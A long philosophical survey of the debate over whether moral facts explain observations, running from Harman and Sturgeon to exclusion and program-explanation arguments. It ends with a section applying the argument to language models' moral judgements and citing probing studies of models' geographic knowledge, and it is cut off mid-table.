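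By-products of this kind are common. Suppose a driver takes a bend at 60 miles an hour, where the limit is 30, and skids off the road. If he had been driving legally, he would have been going 30 or less and would have stayed on the road. The illegality of his driving passes the test, but it had no effect on the tyres. The car's speed explains the skid, and together with the speed limit it also explains why the driving was illegal.

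We can confirm this by imagining a different law. If the limit had been 70, the same car at the same speed would have skidded the same way. But we cannot separate the wrongness of burning the cat from its cruelty in this way unless we suppose that cruelty might not be wrong.

A more familiar by-product is a barometer's fall before a storm. It passes the test only if we reason backwards from effect to cause, and say that if the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure would not have dropped. Many philosophers, following David Lewis, think we should not normally reason this way about what would have happened. If someone had jammed the needle, the storm would still have come. The speeding car is a closer match for the cat. Given the law, driving at that speed simply is illegal, and the speed does not cause the illegality in the way that low pressure causes the needle to fall.

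Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar objection in 1996, in a book she wrote with Harman. In her example, Alice gives Bert a banana because she promised to, although it requires a large sacrifice and she could have got away with breaking her word. Someone judges that Alice acted justly. Thomson says we can explain this judgement by the fact that Alice kept her word, without citing the justice of what she did. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare generalize the example. If Alice's keeping her word explains why someone thinks well of her, there is nothing left for her goodness to explain, and the same is supposed to hold for every moral belief.

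Nick Zangwill, whose chapter follows Sturgeon's in Dreier's volume, thinks the debate would do better without such counterfactuals. Sturgeon claims that if Hitler hadn't been depraved, we would not all have believed he was. Zangwill questions this claim and asks whether "we" includes pre-war Germans, many of whom did not think Hitler was depraved even though he was. Sturgeon can accept this point, since he thinks it is usually an empirical question whether a particular person's judgements would change with the moral facts. But Zangwill also points out that a counterfactual can be true without reporting a cause, and examples like the speeding car show that he is right.

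Sturgeon had already qualified the test, however. He presented it as something that is "natural to think", not as a definition of explanatory relevance, and used it to answer Harman's charge of irrelevance. By 2006 he was noting that critics do not accept the test as sufficient, and he went on to answer the by-product charge in other ways. The test shows that Harman's original reason for dismissing moral explanations was inadequate, but it cannot by itself show that any of those explanations are correct.

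### Sturgeon's answers

Sturgeon replied to Harman in the same supplement with *Harman on Moral Explanations of Natural Facts* (1986). He returned to the by-product charge in the 2006 chapter, where he argues that it proves too much. According to physicalists, pain depends on physical states of the body that are enough to make someone wince, yet almost nobody concludes that pain never makes people wince. Biological and social facts also depend on facts of other kinds. There is no agreed account of how such higher-level facts cause anything, so Sturgeon thinks it is unfair to count this against moral facts alone.

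He also denies that moral and non-moral explanations have to compete. Harman asked whether we need moral facts to explain anything, while Sturgeon asks whether it is reasonable to believe the explanations that cite them. A secular explanation of an apparent miracle gives us reason to give up the religious one. But someone who explains the anti-slavery movement in carefully non-moral terms can also believe that people turned against slavery because it was so unjust. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that this claim is weaker than the claim that moral facts belong to the best explanation.

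Warren Quinn and Robert Audi thought that we need moral facts less than we need pain to explain what we observe. Most people who see someone wince don't know what is happening in that person's nervous system, so they can't cite that instead of pain. But people who call a government unjust can usually say what makes it unjust, and they can cite those features instead of the injustice. Audi suggested that we could explain a revolution by the seizure of land, arbitrary curfews and police brutality, without mentioning injustice.

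Sturgeon replies that "arbitrary" and "brutality" are already evaluative terms. Audi anticipates this and offers plainer descriptions, such as soldiers occupying farmland, clearing the streets at night and clubbing people who are not protesting. But soldiers might occupy farmland as part of a just programme of land reform, or clear the streets of people who are trying to stop it. Adding enough detail to rule this out tends to reintroduce evaluative words. Thomson's example has the same problem. If Alice stole the banana, keeping her word does not make her act just, and saying the banana was rightfully hers adds another moral claim.

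Sturgeon also thinks that what people know about a fact cannot determine whether it has effects. If everyone learned to recognise the physical basis of pain tomorrow, pain would still make people wince. This seems to refute the idea that moral facts have no effects *because* we know what they depend on.

Sturgeon even doubts that critics have a clear and uncontroversial version of supervenience to rely on. If moral properties are themselves natural, then trivially they cannot vary while every natural property stays the same. It is not obvious, though, that moral properties depend on non-moral ones. If goodness just is pleasure, then pleasure is a moral property, and two experiences might differ in how pleasant they are but be alike in every other way. If we limit the claim to properties that we can describe in non-moral words, its truth depends on how rich our vocabulary is.

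Sturgeon's own test requires just that, on any reasonable moral view, this particular act would have been innocent only if it had not been cruel. He does not need a general principle of supervenience.

These answers show that moral facts can depend on natural facts without being idle. But the illegality of speeding also depends on other facts, and it doesn't make cars skid. Sturgeon still needs a reason to think that moral facts are more like pain than like illegality. He points out that people readily say that injustice caused a rebellion, or that decency stopped someone from doing something. Nobody would say anything similar about the case Thomson offers as a clear example of an idle moral property. This is some evidence, but people also say that illegal driving causes accidents, without meaning that its illegality contributes to them.

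Some critics thought the realists had not made their case. Jobe (1990), in *Sturgeon's Defence of Moral Realism*, argued that Sturgeon fails on every main point, including his claim that people's moral qualities help explain what they do. Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, concluded that Sturgeon's fellow realists had shown neither that moral facts are relevant to explanations nor that explanations need them. Other philosophers have tried to repair Sturgeon's reply, for example with "program explanations", in which a higher-level fact ensures that some lower-level cause is present.

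### Moral facts that explain actions but not beliefs

Zangwill accepts many of Sturgeon's examples. He agrees that Hitler's depravity helps explain what Hitler did, and that Woodworth's character helps explain why people died. But he denies that moral facts ever explain moral beliefs, so he rejects Sturgeon's explanations of why DeVoto thought Woodworth was no good and why people opposed slavery on moral grounds.

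Zangwill starts by observing that nobody can sensibly call a person bad and then say that nothing makes him bad. Anyone who makes a moral judgement must think the moral property holds because of some natural features. In other areas, people can identify a thing without knowing what underlies it. They could recognise water, for instance, long before anyone knew about H2O, and chemists could then investigate how the two were related.

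In morality, by contrast, people can find out that someone is bad only from her natural features and a view about which features make people bad. Zangwill sets aside cases where they rely on someone else's word or generalise from past examples. He compares this to a London double-decker bus, where the only way to the upper deck is from the lower one. He concludes that moral beliefs do not respond causally to moral facts.

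Sturgeon agrees that moral facts can affect people's beliefs only through the moral outlook they already have. But he finds it strange that Hitler's depravity could change the course of history yet play no part in the much smaller event of someone coming to believe he was depraved.

He also describes an example from Joseph Horowitz's book about the conductor Arturo Toscanini. According to Horowitz, Toscanini was a great conductor, but his greatness did not explain why much of the American public believed he was. The causes included his well-known opposition to fascism, the public's longing for a hero from European culture, and skilful promotion by the president of RCA, which sold his recordings. Horowitz needed a lot of historical evidence to support this. Sturgeon says that if Zangwill were right about values in general, Horowitz could have known without research that Toscanini's greatness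 did not explain the public's belief.

Horowitz does seem to be asking a real historical question. Zangwill could reply that the question is whether audiences were responding to the publicity or to what they heard, such as the tempo and the balance of the orchestra. If features like these made the performances great, a careful listener could come to believe that Toscanini was a great conductor by hearing them, and Sturgeon would still have to show that Toscanini's greatness added anything to the explanation.

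## If natural facts already do the explaining, what is left for moral facts?

Either Toscanini's greatness or his tempo and balance could explain what his audiences believed, and most moral explanations have a similar alternative that cites natural facts. Koons (2000), in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?*, compares two explanations of a slave revolt. People might ordinarily say that the overseer's cruelty led to it. A more detailed explanation is that his treatment of the slaves caused them great suffering, which made them resentful and led them to revolt. This second explanation seems complete even though it doesn't mention cruelty.

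A rival explanation like this is always available because moral facts supervene on natural ones. Natural facts, such as floggings or short rations, made the overseer's treatment cruel, and a defender of Harman can cite those facts instead of the cruelty. This is the exclusion problem, in which natural facts that are enough to produce an effect seem to exclude the moral fact from any part in producing it.

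### The exclusion argument

Zhong (2010), in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation*, states the problem using an argument that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed mainly for mental properties. Applied to the overseer, it runs roughly like this:

1. Whenever someone's treatment of others is cruel, it has natural features that suffice to make it cruel.
2. The natural features of the overseer's treatment were enough to cause the revolt.
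3. An event does not have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself, except by coincidence.
4. The cruelty of the treatment is not the same thing as its natural features.
5. So the cruelty did not cause the revolt.

The exception in the third premise covers cases like two hunters who shoot a tiger at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed it. It would be odd if every effect of a cruel act had two sufficient causes in this way. Kim supports the second premise with causal inheritance, the principle that on any given occasion a higher-level property has no causal powers beyond those of the lower-level property that realises it. When a dropped glass breaks, for example, its fragility seems to contribute nothing beyond what its molecular structure contributes.

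Reductive naturalists can reject the fourth premise, because if cruelty is identical to some natural property, there is only one cause and no other for it to exclude. Cornell realists don't accept this identity. They usually compare moral properties with mental ones. On a functionalist theory of mind, pain is whatever state plays a certain role, and different physical states can play it in a dog and a bat. Moore (1992), in *Moral Reality Revisited*, calls his moral realism naturalistic in the same sense that this theory of mind is physicalist.

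Thomson has a narrower argument, which targets moral beliefs and is not meant to apply to pain. She holds that when someone believes something on the basis of evidence, the fact believed can explain the belief only if it explains the evidence. An apple's redness explains why it looks red to Jones, so it can explain why Jones believes it is red. But the wrongness of burning the cat does not explain why the children are burning it, so it cannot explain the onlooker's belief that burning it is wrong.

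Zhong replies with the case of Linda, a neuroscientist who sees certain nerve fibres firing in Stephen's brain and infers that he is in pain. If the firing realises the pain, the pain does not explain the firing. But Stephen's pain surely helps explain why Linda thinks he is in pain.

Zhong goes on to discuss a difference between pain and wrongness. Scientists could connect nerve fibres with pain because they already had other ways of telling who was in pain, but nobody learned that burning cats is wrong by first detecting wrongness some other way and then noticing that it went along with burning cats. Zhong answers that moral facts might still prove useful by unifying explanations, so the case for them depends largely on whether they do.

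### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a general account of how higher-level properties explain things. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument for Moral Realism*, describes their example of a glass container that cracks when the water in it reaches 100°C. A process explanation cites the particular molecules that struck the glass, while a program explanation cites the temperature. The temperature ensured that some molecules would strike the glass hard enough to crack it, without itself striking the glass. Someone who knows the temperature therefore knows that the glass would have cracked even if different molecules had been near it, which a list of collisions leaves out.

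Suppose the overseer halved the slaves' rations, and their hunger led to the revolt. Suppose also that if he hadn't, he would have flogged people for working slowly or sold their children, and that either would have provoked a revolt too. Someone who knows that the overseer's cruelty led to the revolt would expect more food to make no difference as long as he was free to be cruel in another way, while someone who knows only about the rations might think that more food would have prevented it.

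David Brink, another Cornell realist, makes the same point about apartheid South Africa. He thinks racial oppression explains the protests better than the particular restrictions in force do, because slightly different restrictions would also have led to protests.

Program explanation can also separate cruelty from the idle properties that pass Sturgeon's counterfactual test. The illegality of speeding does not program for a skid, because the driver could have broken the law by driving slowly without a licence. Thomson's example of an idle property is the rudeness of Donald, who shouts "Boo!" while a speech is being recorded. If Donald had not been rude, there would have been no "Boo!" on the tape. But he could have been rude silently, so his rudeness did not ensure the sound. The overseer's cruelty did ensure the revolt if every form of cruelty open to him would have led to one.

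Field (2010) notes in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety of Moral Realism?* that Sturgeon never explicitly gave this reply. Alex Miller developed it for him in 2003 and then rejected it. Miller objects that program explanations help only because people know so little. A being who knew every natural fact, and what each possible treatment would have done to the slaves, would not need to hear about cruelty. Miller thinks we should believe only in the properties that such a being would need in its explanations. Similarly, "Red sky at night, sailor's delight" is a useful rule but a poor basis for a theory of the atmosphere.

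Mark Nelson defended program explanation against Miller in 2006, and Paul Bloomfield later joined him. As Field presents it, the dispute is over whether a being with unlimited knowledge would still need a program explanation to understand why a certain counterfactual is true. In the overseer's case, the counterfactual would be that the slaves would have revolted even on full rations. Field sides with Miller. What would have happened on full rations depends on what we hold fixed, such as whether the overseer reaches for the whip instead or becomes kinder. A being who knew the whole context would already know this, and could then explain the revolt by the effects of the whip.

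Field may be right about such a being, but it's not clear why its needs should settle what exists. If it could follow every particle, it might not need pain or DNA either. Sinclair also points out that people can hardly use Miller's standard, since they don't occupy the unlimited viewpoint. He suggests the weaker conclusion that a good explanation gives people with limited knowledge a reason to believe in the properties it cites. They might later have to give up that belief, as with any other conclusion from evidence.

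### Which fact made the difference?

On difference-making accounts of causation, a cause is something whose absence or alteration would have changed the effect, or at least its probability. Zhong uses these accounts to reverse the exclusion argument.

Suppose a driver stops at a scarlet traffic light. If the light had not been scarlet, it would probably have been another shade of red, and she would still have stopped. If it had not been red, she would have driven on. So the light's being red made the difference, rather than its particular shade. Zhong reasons the same way about Sam, who often helps people at a cost to himself. Some complex psychological state realises Sam's compassion, but he would also have helped in a slightly different compassionate state. On this view, the cause of his helping is his compassion, rather than the particular state that realises it.

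Zhong goes too far when he concludes that the exact shade, or the exact psychological state, was not a cause. His reasoning would also imply that the particular neurons that fired when Ivan was in pain did not cause him to go to the hospital. Zhong also gives Peter Railton's example of an effect that does not depend on its cause. A city sets up a projector to show a hologram of a much-loved tree the instant anyone steals it. A visitor who sees the real tree would have had the same experience if it had been stolen, but the tree still caused her experience.

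The third premise of the exclusion argument does not seem to apply here. The two hunters are separate causes, and either could have missed. But scarlet is a way of being red, so a light's colour and its shade are not rival causes of a driver's stopping. If halving the rations was the overseer's way of being cruel, his cruelty and the short rations need not be rival causes either.

Zhong also considers the view that causes raise the probability of their effects. Here are his numbers, with an invented story attached. Suppose 30% of overseers are cruel. Of these, 60% withhold food and 40% rule by terror. The chance of a revolt is 80% where they withhold food, 30% where they rule by terror, and 40% where the overseer is not cruel. Then:

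Pr(revolt | cruelty) = (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.60

Pr(revolt | no cruelty) = 0.40

Cruelty in general raises the chance of a revolt, but terror, one form of cruelty, lowers it from about 48% without terror to 30% with it. Zhong takes such cases to show that a higher-level property can be a cause when its realiser is not. But if an overseer ruled by terror and the slaves revolted anyway, it would be strange to say that his cruelty caused the revolt, since the form it took made a revolt less likely. The 60% figure is for plantations in general, and we can infer little from it about this one.

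Philosophers of science often use a related account, James Woodward's interventionism. Roughly, one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first while holding other relevant causes fixed. By this standard a barometer's needle does not cause storms, since jamming it does not stop them. To run this test on cruelty, we would have to remove the cruelty while leaving the whip, the hunger and every other natural fact as they were. Supervenience rules this out, since it requires treatment that is naturally the same to be morally the same. Zhong draws the matching conclusion about counterfactuals, that no possible world has the same natural facts without the cruelty, and that it makes no sense to ask which of the impossible worlds is closest to ours.

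Temperature cracks glass, even though nobody can change the temperature of water while leaving the motion of every molecule as it was. So cruelty does not fail the test merely because we cannot change it while holding the natural facts fixed. Woodward says we should not try to hold fixed the facts on which a property supervenes. On this version of the test, we replace the cruel overseer with a kind one and accept all the natural changes that brings. The revolt then probably does not happen. This resembles Sturgeon's test and is about as permissive because rudeness also passes, since making Donald polite would remove the sound from the tape. We also have to ask whether introducing the property in different ways would produce the same effect, and cruelty does better than rudeness on that question.

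All this supports appealing to higher-level causes, but it does not show that any of them are moral. Koons's rival explanation is "great suffering", which is just as general as cruelty, since hunger, flogging and separation from one's children all cause it. To tell the two apart, historians would need cases where the suffering was equal but only some of it was unjust. For example, two villages might go equally hungry, one because of a drought and the other because the landlord seized the harvest. If only the second revolts, suffering alone does not explain the difference. Injustice might, but so might the seizure of the harvest or the villagers' anger about it.

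### What different injustices have in common

On Philip Kitcher's theory, explaining means unifying, and science does this by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. A philosopher who accepts this will care more about how many revolts one account can cover than about what caused a single revolt. Zhong adopts a weaker view, that unification is one virtue of an explanation among several. A natural explanation may go deeper while a moral one covers more cases, and both can be good.

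His example is a pair of societies that both have revolts. One practises racial discrimination, and the other denies its people political rights. Using injustice, we can explain both revolts with the same pattern:

- Societies of this type tend to have revolts when they are unjust.
- This society is unjust.
- So it has a revolt.

If we don't appeal to injustice, we need one pattern linking discrimination to revolts and another linking the lack of political rights to revolts. A critic might combine them by saying that societies tend to have revolts when they have discrimination, lack political rights, or have some other feature on a long list. Zhong answers that such a list does not explain why its items have similar effects.

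He assumes without showing it that different kinds of injustice tend to cause revolts. Many unjust societies have been quiet for centuries, sometimes because revolt was hopeless and sometimes because people accepted their position as natural. To support the generalisation, someone has to explain how injustice leads to unrest and when it doesn't.

Railton offered such an account in his 1986 article "Moral Realism". Roughly, he identifies what is morally right with what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that discounts a group's interests gives that group's members grounds for discontent. If they can organise, their discontent may turn into unrest, which pressures the society to take more account of them. The account also leads us to expect less pressure on behalf of people who cannot organise, such as small children.

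In his 1988 account of goodness, Richard Boyd holds that people need things such as friendship, cooperation and control over their own lives, and that under favourable conditions these goods support one another. Mutual respect and political democracy help hold them together. Boyd compares goodness to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of traits because common mechanisms keep the traits together, even though no short definition covers every member. If he is right, goodness is a natural kind, and we can study what sustains or damages it.

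These are real explanations, and evidence could count against them. But a sceptic can accept everything Railton says about interests and discontent and still deny that it has anything to do with moral rightness. Railton can reply that rightness is the property he describes. That avoids the exclusion problem, but it reduces rightness to a natural property, and the social history cannot show that this reduction is correct. We would also have to ask whether fully informed and impartial people would approve of killing the patient in Room 306, and what to conclude if they would.

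### Are moral explanations ever the best ones?

Brian Leiter argued in 2001 that other explanations are better than moral ones. Cline (2015) reports one of Leiter's examples in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*. Moral realists often say that honesty produces trust, but Leiter thinks it is better to say that the *perception* of honesty does. People trust a swindler with a good reputation but not an honest person with a bad one.

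The same move works against the explanation of the village revolt. The villagers will not revolt against a landlord who secretly seized the harvest if they blame the weather, but they may revolt if there was a drought and they wrongly think he took the grain. Koons similarly thinks that when someone says "I returned the wallet because it was the right thing to do," the real cause is that the person *believed* it was right.

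These substitutions often cite a later step in the same causal chain. If people think a shopkeeper is honest because she has been honest for twenty years, her honesty explains their trust through their opinion of her. Cline finds it strained to deny this, and adds that people plausibly thought there was racial oppression in South Africa because there was. Leiter's substitution is more damaging when people would have held the belief whether or not it was true, which historians have to determine case by case.

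Leiter also complains that some moral explanations, such as that Hitler gave his orders because he was depraved, only restate what they are supposed to explain. If being depraved just means being disposed to do such things, the explanation is like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

Zhong discusses a general form of this problem because he thinks moral properties are functional properties, which we identify partly by what they do. His first answer is that a property's role might only make an effect likely, in which case it is not trivial that the effect occurs. His second is that causal relations are only part of a moral property's role. If an act is right, people have a reason to do it, and giving someone a reason is not the same as causing them to act. So it can be informative to learn that someone did something because it was right.

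Explaining Hitler's orders by his depravity is also somewhat informative, because it rules out the possibility that he gave them only because others had threatened or deceived him. But a historian would learn more by asking what kind of depravity it was.

### Does "cruel" contain a moral judgement?

Philosophers call words like "cruel", "honest" and "selfish" thick because they seem to both describe and evaluate. Thin words like "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe little. Cline argues that if thick words are merely descriptive, Cornell realists lose their best explanations.

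He relies on a theory that Pekka Väyrynen defended in 2013. One of Väyrynen's arguments is about which implications remain when we deny a sentence. "Anna regrets drinking instant coffee this morning" implies that she drank it and that she feels bad about it. "Anna doesn't regret drinking instant coffee this morning" still implies that she drank it, but not that she feels bad about it. The bad feelings are therefore part of what the first sentence asserts, while the drinking is part of the background.

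Now suppose someone says that Madonna's stage show is lewd, and a friend replies that it isn't. The friend is denying that the show is explicit enough to count as lewd, not that lewd shows are bad, so the badness seems to be in the background too. But speakers can reject the badness without contradicting themselves, by saying that whether or not the show is lewd, there is nothing bad about its being explicit. By contrast, nobody can sensibly say that whether or not Anna drank the coffee, she regrets drinking it. Väyrynen concludes that badness is not part of what "lewd" means, and that listeners infer it because they know which attitudes people who use the word tend to have.

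If "cruel" works this way, someone with no moral views can agree that the overseer's cruelty caused the revolt, just as someone who sees nothing wrong with lewdness can agree that lewd behaviour led to Jim Morrison's arrest in 1969. This account of "cruel" would also undermine Sturgeon's reply to Audi that "brutality" is already an evaluative word.

Cornell realists could fall back on thin explanations, but Cline thinks these are poor. Mother Teresa's selfless charity explains her Nobel Prize better than her goodness does, since many good people would never be candidates. Someone who hears only that Woodworth was "no damned good" cannot tell whether he robbed banks or was rude in public, let alone why he failed the Donner Party. Brink had argued that thin terms can yield predictions when combined with further assumptions. If good people tend to keep promises even when this takes great sacrifice,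 and Zenobia is good, she will probably keep hers. Cline answers that her trustworthiness would support the same prediction better, because some good people are more trustworthy than others.

Cline assumes Väyrynen's theory rather than defending it, and admits that it is controversial. "Cruel" is also a harder case for the theory than "lewd". Many people see nothing wrong with lewdness, but few would call an act cruel and add that this is no objection to it. Väyrynen can explain this by saying that nearly everyone shares an attitude to cruelty. His opponents can say that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, or that nobody could tell which new cases count as cruel without understanding what people object to in earlier ones.

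Cline also allows that some thin explanations may be useful because they are general. For example, moral goodness might explain a flourishing life better than any particular virtue does. But a reductive naturalist can accept that explanation too, so it would not favour Cornell realism.

### From moral words to moral properties

Sinclair accepts that moral explanations are sometimes good and that we would lose information without them. But he objects to inferring from good moral explanations that moral properties exist, because a word can be useful in an explanation without standing for a property.

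His example is David, who says that the protests in South Africa resulted from the regime's injustices. According to expressivists, David is expressing disapproval when he uses the word "injustices". Suppose he disapproves of any regime with feature A, B or C, all of which can be described in non-moral terms. People who know this learn from his remark that the regime had one of these features and that this feature helped to cause the protests. If any of the three would have had the same effect, they learn more from his remark than they would if he had mentioned only feature A, even though the remark doesn't refer to a property of injustice.

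Realists may reply that we should take words to refer to properties unless we have a reason not to. Sinclair answers that we interpret "round" this way because no other interpretation is available, whereas moral words have another. He suggests that realists look for people who offer moral explanations without caring about morality, since it would be hard to say that they are expressing moral attitudes. An expressivist might say that a historian who does this is using "unjust" to mean "what most people call unjust".

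Sinclair's argument counts only against people who use moral explanations to *prove* realism, whereas Sturgeon was at first just answering Harman.

If nothing unites A, B and C except David's disapproval, it is a remarkable coincidence that each would have provoked protests. The most likely explanation is that the protesters object to much the same things as David does. An expressivist can therefore answer Zhong's question about what different injustices have in common by saying that people resent them. A realist will then ask why people resent such different arrangements, and Railton's answer is that they all damage people's interests.

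### Do moral facts have to explain anything?

Koons grants Harman that moral facts cause nothing, but thinks realists can still hold that there are moral truths. He argues that epistemic facts, which are facts about what is justified or rational to believe, cause nothing either. A scientist might say that she used a double-blind study because it was the best way to find out whether a drug was toxic. By Harman's reasoning, the cause was her *belief* that it was the best way. If we must reject moral claims because moral facts cause nothing, we must also reject claims about justification. But science can't do without those, and Harman's own argument depends on a claim about what people are justified in believing.

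According to Koons, moral and epistemic claims can be true even if they don't refer to anything that has effects, just as claims about the average American can. He thinks epistemic claims are justified because they are an essential part of successful practices such as science, and he argues that moral claims can be justified in a similar way.

Epistemic facts may explain more than Koons says. On some theories, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and the reliability of a navigator's methods helps explain why her ships arrive. Koons replies that on such theories justification is a relation between a belief and its causes, and relations cause nothing. When one pool ball knocks another into a pocket, the balls cause the movement, not the relation between them. But the distance between two magnets is a relation, and it helps explain how strongly they attract each other. If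 epistemic facts can explain things in this way, Harman could keep them and still reject moral facts. He did think that epistemic facts might reduce to natural ones, but Koons argues that if they do, nothing in principle prevents moral facts from reducing too.

Elizabeth Tropman (2013) objects to the demand for explanation itself. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, reconstructs her argument using Thomson's example, in which a man called Charles judges that Alice acted justly. Critics say that Charles's belief is credible only if the justice of Alice's act explains why someone believes it was just. Tropman replies that explaining a belief could support the moral claim only if the belief were already credible. So the critics have to assume the credibility of moral beliefs to challenge it.

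Tilley thinks this confuses the content of Charles's belief with the fact that he has it. People dispute whether Alice acted justly, but they agree on the psychological fact that Charles thinks she did. If the justice of her act is part of a very good explanation of that fact, we gain at least a little reason to think she acted justly, even if Charles's belief had no credibility beforehand. Tilley compares this to asking whether galaxies explain an astronomer's belief that there are billions of them. The question may or may not be wise, but it doesn't assume that her belief is true.

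He adds that most critics make only the weaker demand, which is that explaining something is necessary for credibility but may not be sufficient. Tropman's argument does not apply to that version, so realists still have to show either that moral facts explain something or that people can know them in some other way.

### Explaining things and depending on minds

Sinclair notes that even if injustice is part of the best explanation of many revolts, as realists claim, this need not show that injustice is independent of minds. The argument gives moral properties the same standing as the properties that scientists cite, such as charge and temperature, and philosophers disagree about whether even those are wholly independent of our theories.

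The value of a currency, like the price of a diamond, depends on minds but still explains events. Its collapse can program for the fall of a government if it ensures that people will be unable to buy some necessity, whether bread, fuel or something else.

Injustice might be like this. Suppose an arrangement is unjust if the people living under it would resent it once they fully understood how it affected them. Many different arrangements could then be unjust, and injustice would tend to provoke revolts as people came to understand their situation. This would satisfy Jackson and Pettit and give Zhong his unified pattern. But injustice would consist in facts about what people would resent. Cline makes a similar suggestion about goodness. He thinks that if being good leads to a flourishing life, Harman or Railton could say the same thing in terms of what a person's "ideally reasoning self would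 prescribe".

A realist who holds that moral facts are independent of everyone's attitudes therefore faces a difficulty. Injustice explains revolts best if it is closely tied to what people resent or would come to resent. If an arrangement could be unjust even though nobody would ever resent it, however much they knew, its injustice would be much harder to detect from what people do.

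## Do the training data and objective fully explain a model's moral judgements?

A historian looking for the effects of injustice can study what people did about it, but a language model learns only from what people wrote and, later, from how they rated its answers. So when a user describes children setting fire to a cat and a model answers "wrong", Harman's argument seems to apply even more directly than it did to the onlooker, who saw the fire.

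Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so the version here extends Harman's and Sturgeon's premises. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, one of the nearest discussions, Lu (2026) asks how the main metaethical theories would apply to an AI system with its own ethics. Lu cites Sturgeon as a naturalist but does not discuss Harman's argument about observation.

### Training in place of upbringing

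Harman explained the onlooker's judgement by the fire and her upbringing. For a model, the prompt takes the place of the fire, and training takes the place of the upbringing:

1. The model's answer depends only on its weights, the prompt and some randomness in choosing the word.
2. The corpus, the ratings, the training objective and the training procedure determined the weights.
3. The objective rewards the model for predicting the next token, and later for giving answers that raters prefer. It contains no term for being right about morality.
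4. So we can explain the answer completely without mentioning that burning the cat is wrong.
5. A moral judgement is evidence for moral facts only if those facts help to explain it.
6. So the model's answer is evidence about its training, and not about what is wrong.

Even when raters prefer an answer for moral reasons, the weight update uses only their preference, and it would use a bigot's preference in the same way.

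The second premise has to include the procedure because the data and objective alone don't determine the result. The result also depends on the size and design of the network, its random starting weights and the order in which it receives the text. Two runs on the same corpus can produce models that differ on hard cases. But none of these details is a moral fact, so they don't help the realist.

The argument is in one way stronger for models than for people, because developers can keep every document a model learned from and could in principle repeat the training and get nearly the same model. Nobody has a full record of the onlooker's upbringing, so Harman could only suppose that it explained her reaction.

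Training does sometimes seem to fully explain a model's moral judgements. According to Lu, most current models, when asked for their view of human ethics, give answers that support a kind of pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral values that can conflict. Lu attributes this to the principles developers chose and to training on human preferences, which favours answers that please users. Hardly anyone would treat these answers as a reason to become a pluralist. The question is whether we should treat the model's judgement about the cat any differently.

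Sturgeon's counterfactual test gives the same two results for the model as it did for the onlooker, depending on whether we let the prompt change or keep it word for word. But we can also apply the test to the model's training. If slavery had caused much less suffering, fewer people would have written against it, and models would have learned from different text. Here the moral facts would affect the model through the corpus, which the second premise already includes. We can therefore accept everything the argument says about training and still think that moral facts helped to shape the corpus.

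### Screening off

The route from an act to a model's judgement looks like this:

features of acts → human judgements → corpus and ratings → trained model

Each step loses or distorts something. People keep many of their judgements to themselves, write things they do not believe, and make up stories about crimes that never happened. Developers then discard a lot of what they collect.

Once we know what happened at one step, earlier steps tell us nothing more about later ones. If "corpus" covers the text, the ratings and every other detail of the training, then:

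Pr(model | corpus, judgements, features) = Pr(model | corpus)

Once we know what text is in the training corpus, knowing how it came to be written doesn't help us predict the model's weights. Suppose the corpus contains a sentence about a man beating a horse. Learning that the author witnessed the beating, made it up, or secretly approved of it wouldn't change our prediction, because those facts can affect training only through the tokens in the corpus.

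However, an earlier cause can still explain an effect when a later cause screens it off, that is, when the earlier cause adds no information about the effect once the later one is known. For example, someone who has a photographic negative learns nothing more about the print by visiting the mountain in the picture, but the print still shows a mountain because there was one in front of the camera.

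The fourth premise of the argument is therefore true but less damaging than it looks. We can explain the model's answer without mentioning either the wrongness of the act or anyone's opinion of it. Nobody concludes from this that human opinions had no influence on the model, so the premise alone doesn't show that wrongness had none.

Lu proposes that an AI system has its own ethics if its capacities for moral reasoning, intention and reflection explain its moral behaviour better than externally imposed rules or training do. Lu thinks current systems do not meet this standard. The standard can wrongly suggest that training and these capacities are rival explanations. If training gave a model a capacity for moral reasoning, both would explain its answers, just as years of lessons and the resulting skill both explain how a pianist plays.

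A complete record of the training may not even be the best explanation. Developers at different companies use different corpora, yet their models agree that burning a cat for fun is wrong. No single corpus can explain that agreement, but a feature shared by all of them can. The obvious candidate is that most people who write about cruelty to animals condemn it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* likewise traces the arrangement of moral directions inside models to corpus statistics. That leaves open why human writing has those statistics, which depends on why people make the moral judgements they do.

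### What models learn about cities

Training explains everything a model learns from text in the same way it explains the model's moral judgements. If a user asks about the charge on a proton and the model answers "positive", its training explains the answer, and the training text screens off the facts about protons. If screening off showed that moral facts explain nothing, it would show the same about protons, and Harman would lose the contrast he wanted to draw between ethics and physics.

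Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, measured how much models learn about geography in this way. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, through Llama-2 models, which had learned from text alone, and recorded the internal activity at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity.

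They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average position. The largest model scored 0.911 on places left out of the probe's training. It scored 0.864 on a separate set of places in the United States, but only 0.359 within New York City, where many of the places were obscure.

A probe could score highly even if the model had nothing like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model's activity might indicate only which country a place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. To check this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the average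 error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to get the direction of a left-out country right but not its position.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a much simpler method using static word vectors. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near a given word. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place's name gave scores of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same dataset. Some names belong to several places, so he also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The comparison below covers the places that had such a vector.

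| Representation | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, 7-billion-parameter version | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km |

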